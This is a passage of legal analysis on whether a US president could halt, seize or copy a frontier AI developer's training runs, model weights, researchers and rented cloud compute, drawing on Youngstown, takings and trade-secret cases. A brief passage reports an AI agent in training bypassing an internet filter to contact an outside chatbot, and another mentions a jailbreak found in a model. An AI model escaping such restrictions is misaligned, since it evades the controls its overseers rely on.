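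The president's best reply is to accept Black's test and argue that a brief halt is not lawmaking. Suppose engineers see a system in training break into outside computers, and the president orders that run to stop for two days. He has set no policy for the industry. He could argue that he is executing existing law, since breaking into computers is already a federal crime. Or he could argue that he is defending against an attack. Burton's opinion in the steel case left open whether a president may do that on his own authority.

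The execution argument is the weaker of the two. Criminal laws have their own procedures, in which officials ask a judge for a warrant or charge someone, and it may be unclear whom to charge if nobody told the system to attack. The defence argument covers only the attack. Once engineers have contained the system, what safeguards it needs before training resumes is a policy question. A 30-day halt would also give Congress time to act, and its members have already drafted shutdown bills.

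A president might instead look for authority in the Defense Production Act, using the gold order as a model. That order closed an industry for the stated purpose of conserving equipment. According to a dissent in the U.S. Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, that court's majority found that the order was "not an allocation order, as it purported to be". The Supreme Court reversed and accepted that the board could have more than one purpose. A president could similarly assign scarce chips to defence work, which would pause training as a by-product. But he would then be relying on a statute, and his explanation would look false if the chips sat idle.

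### Five orders to one developer

Suppose officials fear what a developer's next model will be able to do, although nobody has yet seen it do harm. No statute authorizes the president to act, and he considers five orders, each more severe than the last.

| Order | Power without a statute? | Taking? | Fourth Amendment seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the training run | Doubtful, since it is still a command | Probably not | No, though a demand for files may be a search |
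| Halt the run for 30 days | Doubtful; stronger for a few days if an attack is under way | Probably not | Probably not, unless officials take control of the machines |
| Ban all runs above a threshold | No, because it is a general rule | Not at first; the claim grows with time | Probably not |
| Hand over the weights | No, outside an extreme emergency | Yes if the government takes the only copy; less certain for a duplicate | Yes for the only copy; disputed for a duplicate |
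| Operate the company | No, under *Youngstown* | Yes, under *Pewee* | Yes, so a court would ask if it was reasonable |

The reporting order harms the company least, but if no law supports it, it fails Black's test for the same reason as the others. Biden's officials avoided that problem by using the information-gathering title of the Defense Production Act. The War Production Board's gold order, also backed by a statute, required mine owners to keep records and open them to inspectors. The president needs no statute if he only asks for a report and the company agrees.

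Whether the president has the power to issue an order is a separate question from whether the order is a taking, and a threshold ban shows this most clearly. If the president forbade any training run that uses more than 10^26 calculations, the breadth of the ban would weaken the companies' claim for compensation but strengthen their claim that he has no authority. Because the ban would apply to every developer, no American company would fall behind another, and none could easily complain that officials singled it out. Harlan distinguished the gold order from nationwide price controls on this ground. But the ban would also be a standing rule for an entire industry, which Black said a president may not make.

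The government acquires the weights under the fourth order, whereas the earlier orders only stop work. Even if it wants the weights only for safekeeping, the gold-mine case no longer helps it, because Burton relied on the facts that the government had no use for the mines and left them with their owners. The fifth order repeats what Truman did, and the developer would be entitled to compensation if the seizure were lawful.

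If the seizure were unlawful, compensation would be less certain. Black noted in the steel case that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property officials took without authority. Harlan later argued that a lack of authority should not excuse the government from paying. Until the law is settled, a developer's best protection is a quick injunction. The Supreme Court ruled quickly on the steel seizure, 55 days after Truman's order, but a 30-day pause would have ended by then.

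### Pauses without compulsion

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks for much less than any of these five. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can keep training during that time, so taking part delays only that release.

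Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer's lawyer would quote this against a later pause order, but it proves little, because it only explains how to read one section of one order and is not an admission that the president lacks the power. The clause did not prevent the Commerce Department from cutting off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models under export law ten days later.

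BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted to cut the review period in the May draft from 90 days to 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes that draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed.

Critics doubt how voluntary the arrangement will remain. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but notes how much government machinery it creates. In *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, Brown quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who praised the disclaimer but warned that vague criteria could let officials punish companies that have quarrelled with the administration. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Punishing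 a company for declining a review would turn the request into a command, and a court could ask what authority officials had to issue it.

The developers, meanwhile, stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

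OpenAI went further after an agent in training got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

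These voluntary pauses raised no question of power or compensation, because the owners chose to stop, but both sides could still cite them in court. The government could argue that developers now treat pauses as a normal part of the business, so ordering a short one would not upset any reasonable expectation they had when they invested. The developers could answer that a president does not need to compel what they already do. That answer would be weakest if a company decided to restart training before officials thought it safe, as it could under a voluntary pause.

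## Taking code and researchers instead of a plant

A developer's staff can obey a pause by stopping work, but a president who wanted the work to continue under his control would need them to keep doing it well. Truman faced an easy version of this problem. His order, which the Truman Library reproduces, left the steel companies' existing contracts in force and let workers bargain through their union as long as they did not interfere with production. The people in the mills already knew how to make steel, so Commerce Secretary Sawyer did not have to.

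An official in charge of an AI developer could leave everyone in place too. But the weights he had taken would be out of date within months, and he would need the staff to invent something to replace them.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

A government that took everything on a developer's servers would get the weights, the training code, the data and the records of past experiments. jhallard, the former insider, thinks officials could hand all this to a more willing company faster than they could move machinery. But the new company might struggle to use it. A technique built around one model's design may not work in another, and much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down. Researchers guess whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a much larger one. They also choose the settings for an expensive training run partly by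 judgement, and the code often preserves the choices that worked without the reasons for them.

In the seizure he imagines, nobody walks out at first. The government forces a company to retrain its model, and the staff take twice as long as usual. Over the next month, three or four important people resign, their teams reorganise, and delays spread to work that has nothing to do with the government. Officials are slow to notice because they can see test scores and compliance reports but not which company will be ahead in six months. They can replace the chief executive but can't "force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week".

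The scenario is invented, and jhallard is describing a trade he used to work in, whose members have reason to think they are hard to replace. But real events support him. Anthropic's founders were senior OpenAI employees who left after disagreeing with the company about safety, and they caught up with OpenAI without its files.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The directors still had legal control of the weights, the code and the company's name, but they agreed to reinstate him in less than a week.

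Because the employees stayed, nobody learned how badly their departure would have hurt OpenAI. They also had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares, and another employer was ready to hire them. A president could weaken a similar threat to quit by keeping a popular chief executive in charge, as Sawyer kept the steel companies' presidents in their jobs. He might also press other developers not to hire people who left.

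The staff's power may not last. jhallard accepts that a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break under pressure, but that one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would resemble a defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, which suggests some movement in that direction. A government that waited might therefore find a developer easier to control, unless no model can replace the judgement of the last few researchers.

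### Trade secrets as property

A developer can own its trade secrets, though not its researchers' general knowledge. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data so that it could sell pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency use the data to assess other companies' products and publish much of it. The Court held that a trade secret recognised by state law is property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for taking it.

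Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on what the government had promised. From October 1972 to September 1978, a statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company marked as secret and the agency agreed were secret. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted later, because it knew how the agency might use them and submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its pesticides. It also had no claim over earlier data, because nobody had promised to keep them secret and the government had long regulated pesticides.

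Weights and training code that a developer keeps secret would probably qualify as trade secrets. If officials took them by force, the developer would have a stronger claim than most of Monsanto's, because it would not have handed anything over voluntarily. A developer that lends the government a model for testing under Trump's June 2026 order is closer to Monsanto's position, and would be wise to get a written promise of secrecy first.

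### Whether copying a file takes it

Officials who copied the weights and left the original behind could argue that they had taken nothing. In *Monsanto*, the Court repeated an earlier explanation that the owner's loss, not the government's gain, constitutes a taking. The developer would still have its model and could keep selling it. The Court also said in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors, and a copy that the government kept to itself would give competitors nothing. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, also distinguished between an agency using a secret internally and publishing it.

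The Fourth Amendment argument is similar. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer wrote down the serial numbers of stereo equipment in an apartment. The Court held that writing them down was not a seizure because it did not meaningfully interfere with the owner's possession of the equipment.

The developer answers that the most important right in a secret is the right to keep others out. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that the holder of secret data loses its property in them once others are free to use them, even if the holder can still use the data itself. The government is one of those others and may also be a customer. If the Pentagon runs its own copy of a model, it has no reason to buy access and can ignore the developer's limits on surveillance or weapons.

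Some scholars extend this answer to the Fourth Amendment. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (2010) that copying a file can count as seizing it, because the government can then keep the information whatever the owner does. He had taken the opposite view five years earlier, which suggests the question is unsettled.

Compensation would probably depend mostly on what officials do with their copy of the code. If they lock it away as a precaution, the developer would struggle to show a loss. If they run it, the developer has lost a sale. If they give it to a rival, they have destroyed the kind of competitive advantage the Court protected in *Monsanto*.

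Even if copying the weights counted as a taking, the developer could not necessarily stop it. Monsanto failed to get an injunction because Congress had authorised what the agency did and the company could sue for money afterwards. But the Court limited that rule to takings "duly authorized by law". A president who copied the weights on inherent power alone would first have to show that he had the authority.

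### Paying for a business

If the government took over the whole developer, it would have to pay for more than computers and desks. The Supreme Court case *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) arose from the Army's takeover of a family laundry in Omaha in 1942, under a wartime statute, to wash soldiers' clothes. The Army kept most of the 180 employees and had one of the owners stay on as manager. The company had no other plant, so it could not serve its customers until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the customers it had lost.

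Justice Frankfurter, writing for the Court, held that the Army also owed compensation for its temporary use of the laundry's customer connections. An owner who loses only a building can take his business somewhere else, but the Army had carried on the business itself. Frankfurter limited the compensation to "transferable" value, meaning what another owner would pay. This excludes the present owner's special attachment to the property and whatever the government stands to gain from it. Good management counts only to the extent that its benefits would outlast the managers, and Frankfurter thought those benefits would fade unless new managers worked to maintain them.

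That reasoning is a problem for the owners of an AI developer, because the company's value depends so much on people who may leave. If a president holds the company for six months and half its leading researchers resign, the owners get back a much less valuable business. But in *Kimball* the Court refused to measure the loss by comparing the plant's value before and after, and it capped payment for the customer connections at the value of controlling them temporarily. The owners could compare the lost researchers to the damaged washing machines, for which the Army did pay, but a court might reply that the laundry owned its machines and an AI developer does not own its researchers.

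In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled at once partly because it expected government operation of the steel companies to cause damage that would be hard or impossible to measure. That reason is stronger for a company that could lose its place at the frontier in a few months.

### Who can promise the money

Justice Douglas based his concurrence in the steel case on the duty to pay. He reasoned that seizing a plant to settle a labour dispute is a taking, so the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise the seizure or make it lawful afterwards. But he had "no doubt" that the government could condemn a whole industry to promote industrial peace, as long as it paid (quoted in Blackman, 2015, *Justice Douglas on Public Purpose and Federal Eminent Domain in Youngstown*).

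The sums make this argument more persuasive for AI than it was for steel. Crooks and Liars, relaying a report by the news outlet NOTUS, put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June 2026, about a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year. If a president could commit the country to paying that much by signing an order, Congress would have little control over spending. Lawfare notes that even when a company is willing to sell shares to the government, officials can spend only money that Congress has appropriated.

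A temporary seizure would cost less, because the government would owe something like rent. If a court set the annual rent at 5 per cent of $965 billion, the government would owe about $48 billion a year, or $4 billion a month. That is still far more than a president could find in an ordinary contingency budget.

A president's lawyer could make one good reply that was not available in 1952, which is that Congress has already agreed to pay for any taking a court recognises. Four years after the steel case, Congress created the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that pays court judgments against the United States. But Congress set up the fund to pay the government's legal debts, and did not thereby authorise a president to incur them. The owners might not be able to collect from it anyway, since the law is unclear on whether they can recover for a taking that nobody authorised.

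Taking one copy of the weights would be much cheaper, and Douglas's argument would help a developer less in that case. Douglas wrote for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Twin City Power Co.* (1956) that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. A copy might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the armed forces, but if they kept it secret, the developer could claim little more than the fee it would have charged them. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about a five-thousandth of the company's later valuation. An unrestricted copy would cost more than the limited access that contract provided, though the price would fall quickly as the model aged.

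The military could plausibly pay a sum of that size out of money Congress had already given it to buy AI. That would weaken Douglas's premise that the president has no money, but his conclusion might survive, because a budget for purchases does not obviously include permission to take property from an owner who refuses to sell. The price also stays low only while the copy stays secret. If officials gave it to a competitor, or a thief stole it from them, the developer's loss could be many times larger.

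### Strikes, resignations and research

The government could not force the researchers to stay, even if it paid them. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and it binds the government as well as private employers. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect let the state jail people for leaving a job after accepting an advance on their wages. The Court struck down a similar Florida law in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), where Justice Jackson wrote for the majority that a worker's general defence against bad pay and treatment is the right to change employers.

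The main exception is military service. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), the Court held that conscription is not involuntary servitude, but it relied on a statute and on Congress's power to raise armies. The president's authority to draft people expired in 1973, so he would need a new act of Congress to draft a researcher.

Congress has been reluctant to go further. In 1944 Roosevelt asked for a law that would let the government direct civilians to war work, but the resulting bill failed in the Senate the next year. In May 1946, during a strike on railways the government had seized, Truman asked for power to draft people who struck against the government. The House agreed the same day, but the Senate refused. A developer's lawyers could cite these refusals alongside the 1947 vote against authorizing plant seizures.

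A government that has taken over a business can have some power to stop a strike. In October 1946, the U.S. government was running most of the country's soft-coal mines. John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, announced that the union was ending its contract with the government, and the miners walked out, defying a court order. The court fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the order and Lewis's fine. It cut the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that the union promptly withdraw its notice ending the contract and tell its members it had done so.

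The union had relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act, a 1932 statute that limits injunctions in labour disputes. Chief Justice Vinson held that the statute did not protect the government's own employees from such orders, and that miners in seized mines were government employees for this purpose. The holding was limited. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, Vinson declined to say that the miners were federal employees for every purpose. He also relied on Congress's intention, in the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, that a seized mine should become a government facility. Justices Frankfurter and Jackson thought the 1932 statute barred the injunction.

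Truman's 1946 order cited that wartime act as well as his constitutional authority, according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case. A president who seized an AI developer on inherent power alone would have no such act to cite, and so would have trouble showing that Congress meant the researchers to become government employees. The ordinary limits on labour injunctions might therefore still protect them.

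Even with a statute, stopping a strike is different from stopping a resignation. The 1946 order was directed at the union and its leaders and did not require any particular miner to dig coal. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, an individual who quits commits no offence, and no court may order him to work without his consent. A letter like the one at OpenAI would fall somewhere between a strike and a resignation. If 700 people stop work together to force a change and mean to come back, they are on strike and a court might have power to stop them, but if they take jobs elsewhere, they have resigned.

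Compelling research would be harder still. Courts have long refused to order people to perform personal services, partly because judges cannot supervise the quality of the work. A foreman can count the tons of coal a miner produces, but nobody can prove that a researcher withheld a good idea. Even if Congress drafted researchers and officers ordered them to work, the government might not get the research it wanted.

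Two justices in the steel majority worried about where control over workers might lead. Jackson wrote that nobody knew what "powers over labor or property" a president might claim once he had possession (FindLaw). Douglas pointed out that Truman was using the seizure to raise wages, but that a later president might use the same power to hold them down and "regiment labor". An AI seizure would raise both concerns from the first day, because the government would want to keep the staff.

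### Researchers from abroad

The Thirteenth Amendment protects everyone in the United States, whatever their citizenship, but foreign researchers can find it harder to quit. jhallard says many people at frontier developers hold work visas such as the H-1B, which ties its holder to a sponsoring employer. An H-1B holder who resigns generally has up to sixty days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Officials could also speed up visas for staff at cooperative companies and delay them for others.

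The law limits how far officials can pressure researchers to keep working. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court defined involuntary servitude, for a criminal statute, as work compelled by force, by law, or by the threat of either. It added that threatening an immigrant with deportation might be enough. An official who told a researcher to keep working or lose her visa would invite comparison with that example, though refusing a visa for another stated reason would be much harder to challenge.

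A president who seized a developer to protect its secrets might also have to exclude some of the researchers who know how to build its next model. Classified work normally requires a security clearance, which few foreigners can get, and the June 2026 export order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models.

### How far this weakens the president's case

Under Black's rule, it makes no legal difference that a developer's assets are files and people. But the kind of assets matters to a president who claims an emergency, because he has to show that seizure would prevent the harm. Truman could show that, since the steelworkers were willing to work for him. A president who wanted to preserve a national lead would have to persuade a judge that researchers he could not force to stay would go on producing better models. If they were likely to leave, the seizure would do less to preserve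 the lead, which would weaken his claim that it was necessary.

A president who only wanted to secure a dangerous model for a few days would not have this problem. He would need a handful of engineers and perhaps one copy of a file, and would owe little or nothing in compensation.

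## Running a seized developer on rented computers

Engineers who have secured a model still need computers to run it. When Sawyer took over the steel companies, he got the furnaces because the companies owned them. An official who took over OpenAI or Anthropic would get offices, files and contracts, but most of the machines would still belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that the seizure order did not name.

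### Who owns the machines

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Amazon is its main supplier. When Anthropic announced its latest agreement with Amazon, it said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years. It has also arranged for several gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027, mostly in the United States (Anthropic, 2026).

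Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* lists minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic also agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029, according to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

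OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft required it to train and run everything on Microsoft's cloud, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. OpenAI now lists five cloud suppliers: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. It describes even Stargate, its own data-centre programme, as largely a set of partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. A president who wanted to keep all of OpenAI's computers running would therefore have to deal with more companies than a few years ago.

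Google and xAI own much more of their compute, and Google also designs its own chips. SpaceX, which bought xAI, trains the Grok models at its Colossus II data centre, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

Seizing either owner would give the government the machines, but it would also make the government landlord to a rival developer. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic rented the whole of SpaceX's first Colossus site, which has more than 220,000 chips. According to the prospectus, Anthropic also has capacity at Colossus II. Officials running Google's AI work would also have to separate it from search, advertising and a cloud business with many other customers, or take those over too.

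### What officials would need

If a president put an official in charge of Anthropic and wanted its models to keep working, the official would need several things that an order addressed to Anthropic might not provide.

| Need | Who can provide it | Must a second company consent or be compelled? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service under existing contracts | The provider | Not at first, if Anthropic remains the customer and pays |
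| Administrator access to the cloud accounts | Anthropic's staff | Only if the staff refuse and the provider has to reset the accounts |
| Keys that decrypt the weights | Usually Anthropic's staff | Usually not, though the provider may hold a copy of its own |
| Repairs and daily operation | The provider's staff | Yes |
| Chips reserved for other customers | The provider | Yes, and the other customers lose their places |
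| Machines abroad | The provider | Yes, and the host country may object |

An order that left existing contracts in force, as Truman's did, would keep Anthropic as Amazon's customer. Amazon would have little reason to stop service as long as Anthropic paid its bills. But a provider might have the right to end its contract. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX let either side end it on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies have since enlarged that deal, perhaps on different terms. If the government wanted to replace Anthropic as the customer, it would normally need the provider's agreement.

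The bills would also be hard to pay if customers left. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and Anthropic expected to owe SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month from December. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, reported in dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), could cover payments of that size. But many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

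Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through the cloud companies, which bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would therefore hold much of the money that the official needed to pay them.

Officials would also need administrator credentials for the accounts, which they would get from Anthropic's staff. Anyone with these credentials can start and stop the rented machines, read stored files and lock other people out. If the staff refused to hand them over, the provider could reset or suspend the accounts. Control of an account might not be enough to read the weights, though, because a customer can encrypt its files with keys that the provider's employees cannot see. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to approve access to its weights, so officials who wanted a copy would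 need staff willing to approve it.

Keeping the machines running takes people as well. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Amazon's technicians replace failed parts in its buildings, and its engineers know the chips it designed. An official who took over Anthropic would have no authority over these employees, and would need either Amazon's cooperation or a further order to Amazon with its own legal basis.

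Sites abroad create another difficulty. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers more capacity in Asia and Europe for answering customers' requests. OpenAI has planned a site in Abu Dhabi, according to *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. An official with the right credentials might shut down a foreign service from California, but he could not send federal agents into the building without the host country's permission. That country's courts might also order the operator to preserve the files or keep serving local customers.

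A president who only wanted to halt a model would need less from the providers, since they could cut the power or suspend the accounts. But he would have to give orders to all the important ones. Anthropic's software distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so an order to Amazon alone would slow the company but might not stop it.

### Whom the government pays for redirected chips

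A president trying to win an AI race might want more chips than the developer had rented. jhallard expects that officials could move existing capacity to another developer within weeks, if the recipient could use it. New chip orders take months or years. The fastest way to get more capacity would be to tell a cloud company to break its contracts with other customers, and a steel case from the First World War suggests that those customers might receive no compensation.

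A company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company during 1918 at less than the market price. In October 1917, before Allegheny had delivered any, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make in 1918. Officials told Allegheny not to honour the contract and threatened to take over the whole plant if it tried. Omnia sued for its lost profit.

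The Supreme Court ruled against Omnia in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Justice Sutherland wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". The government had to pay Allegheny for the steel it took, but it owed Omnia nothing because it had not taken Omnia's contract, only made it impossible to perform.

A company that had reserved chips would be in much the same position. Suppose a drug company reserves 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, and the market price rises to $3. The contract is then worth about $88 million more than the drug company will pay for it. If the government requisitions the chips from the cloud company at the market price, the cloud company collects that extra $88 million and the drug company loses it. A cloud company could therefore profit from obeying, at a customer's expense.

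The result might be different if officials took over a contract instead of frustrating it. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government had taken over a buyer's contract for an unfinished ship and kept the benefit of the buyer's payments. The Court held that this was a taking of the contract. An official who used Anthropic's discounted capacity for the Pentagon's own work would be doing something similar, and Anthropic could ask for compensation.

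The developer's claim may also depend on whether it buys a service or leases particular machines. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government ordered a Niagara Falls power company to produce electricity for war industries. To meet the order, the company cut off water that a paper mill had a right to draw from its canal. The Court held that the government had taken the mill's right to the water. That right was an interest in land, so the case is an imperfect precedent for chips. But Anthropic is moving towards five-year equipment leases, with partners supplying the buildings and power. A lease of identified chips looks more like the mill's water right than like Omnia's order for steel that nobody had made yet.

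*Omnia* also gives less support to a president who relies on inherent power, because Sutherland described the requisition as lawful and said that Allegheny's duty to deliver came from a statute. A customer who lost its chips to an order that no statute authorized could ask a court to stop the order, and the government would need more than *Omnia* to answer.

The cloud company would have its own reason to ask whether a statute authorized the order. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract to obey an order under the Act. An order based only on the Constitution carries no such protection, so a provider that obeyed it could face lawsuits from every customer it displaced. The provider might argue that the order made performance impossible, but that argument would be hard to maintain if a court later held the order void.

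### More owners and more lawsuits

Renting therefore makes it hard to confine a seizure to one company. The president might have evidence that Anthropic had lost control of a model, but he would have none that Amazon or Microsoft had done anything wrong. If he extended his order to them, he would have to show why their property was necessary too. They can afford to sue, and they would have a stronger factual case than the developer.

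Their lenders might sue as well. In some of Anthropic's arrangements, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion. In October 2026, Broadcom, which guarantees much of the debt, announced another for $63 billion. OpenAI has also relied on the balance sheets of partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave, according to The Information.

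These lenders would have a stronger case than Omnia if they had a legal claim on the chips themselves. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took unfinished boats from a builder that had defaulted, so the builder's unpaid suppliers could not enforce their liens. The Supreme Court held that the suppliers were entitled to compensation. If the government took possession of leased chips, it could owe compensation to creditors with a claim on them, though a lender that only stopped receiving rent might not be entitled to any.

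The number of possible plaintiffs makes an early injunction more likely, because a judge would hear from companies whose customers include hospitals, banks and the government. That number doesn't determine whether the president has power to act, since *Youngstown* would apply to Amazon's data centres as it does to Anthropic's offices.

### What a willing provider could do

A president might avoid most of those lawsuits by persuading the providers to cooperate. They are a few large companies, and all of them want things from Washington. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. If Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's February 2026 ban on dealing with Anthropic, the company would have lost much of its compute without any official entering its offices.

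That pressure has limits. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion, about twelve times the ceiling of a Pentagon contract that Amazon shares with three rivals. A cloud company that handed over one customer's machines would also frighten its other customers, especially foreign ones. But the providers know that demand for chips exceeds supply, so one that lost Anthropic might soon rent the same capacity to someone else. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as saying that it lacks the compute to meet its customers' demand.

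Amazon has more to gain and lose than an ordinary landlord. It has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and an April 2026 company filing valued its stake at roughly $74 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. It resells Claude and also makes competing models. It has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditionally, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

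Amazon's stake would not let it give a president control of Anthropic. Its preferred shares carried no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting stock. Under Anthropic's planned structure for its stock-market listing, a company controlled by the founders would have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust could choose a majority of the directors.

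The events before the export order of June 2026 show another way a provider can matter. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call he had scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. The administration gave Anthropic its ultimatum the next day, reportedly with a 90-minute deadline.

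This account of Jassy's calls comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on one unnamed source, says Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon did not confirm the talks. Its spokesman said that governments often ask for the company's views on security risks and that it does not share the details, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*.

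There is little evidence that Amazon was a supplier turning on a competitor. The order threatened Amazon's investment and took away a product it sold, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every frontier developer's models. The episode also does not show that Amazon would help with a takeover. Amazon gave officials information, and they then dealt with Anthropic directly. Still, a president's lawyer would value a witness who knew the technology and stood to lose money by speaking up.

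Officials might be able to get a current model running without the developer's staff if Amazon or Microsoft helped them. Amazon's help with this could be more useful than its testimony. More than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and the service's documentation has described copying suppliers' models into accounts that Amazon runs and the suppliers cannot enter. Microsoft has a contract that gives it access to some of OpenAI's intellectual property (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in February that its deals with new partners had not changed its terms with Microsoft.

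A willing provider would still need a legal right to run the model for the government. Its contract with the developer presumably limits how it may use the model, and the developer could sue over its trade secrets. For files that a customer only stores in the cloud, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 may also restrict what a provider can voluntarily give the government, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. If Amazon did agree to run its copy of Claude for the Pentagon, the government would have a working model and the computers to run it, but not the researchers needed to build its successor.

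## Free-speech limits on controlling code and model weights

The steel companies had no free-speech objection to Truman's order, because steel carries no message. An AI developer writes code, publishes research and sells a product that answers questions in words, so it could argue that a presidential seizure violates the First Amendment, which forbids "abridging the freedom of speech". An act of Congress authorizing the seizure would overcome the objection that succeeded in *Youngstown*, but not this one, because the First Amendment also limits Congress.

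Courts have accepted that source code, which people can read, can be speech. They have not decided whether model weights are.

### How source code came to count as speech

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export it. Mark and Scher quote his complaint that he was not free to teach the method, present it at conferences or post it in online discussions. In 1996 a federal judge in San Francisco held that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before publication. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code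 to explain ideas to one another.

The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing, and *Bernstein* ended without a binding precedent.

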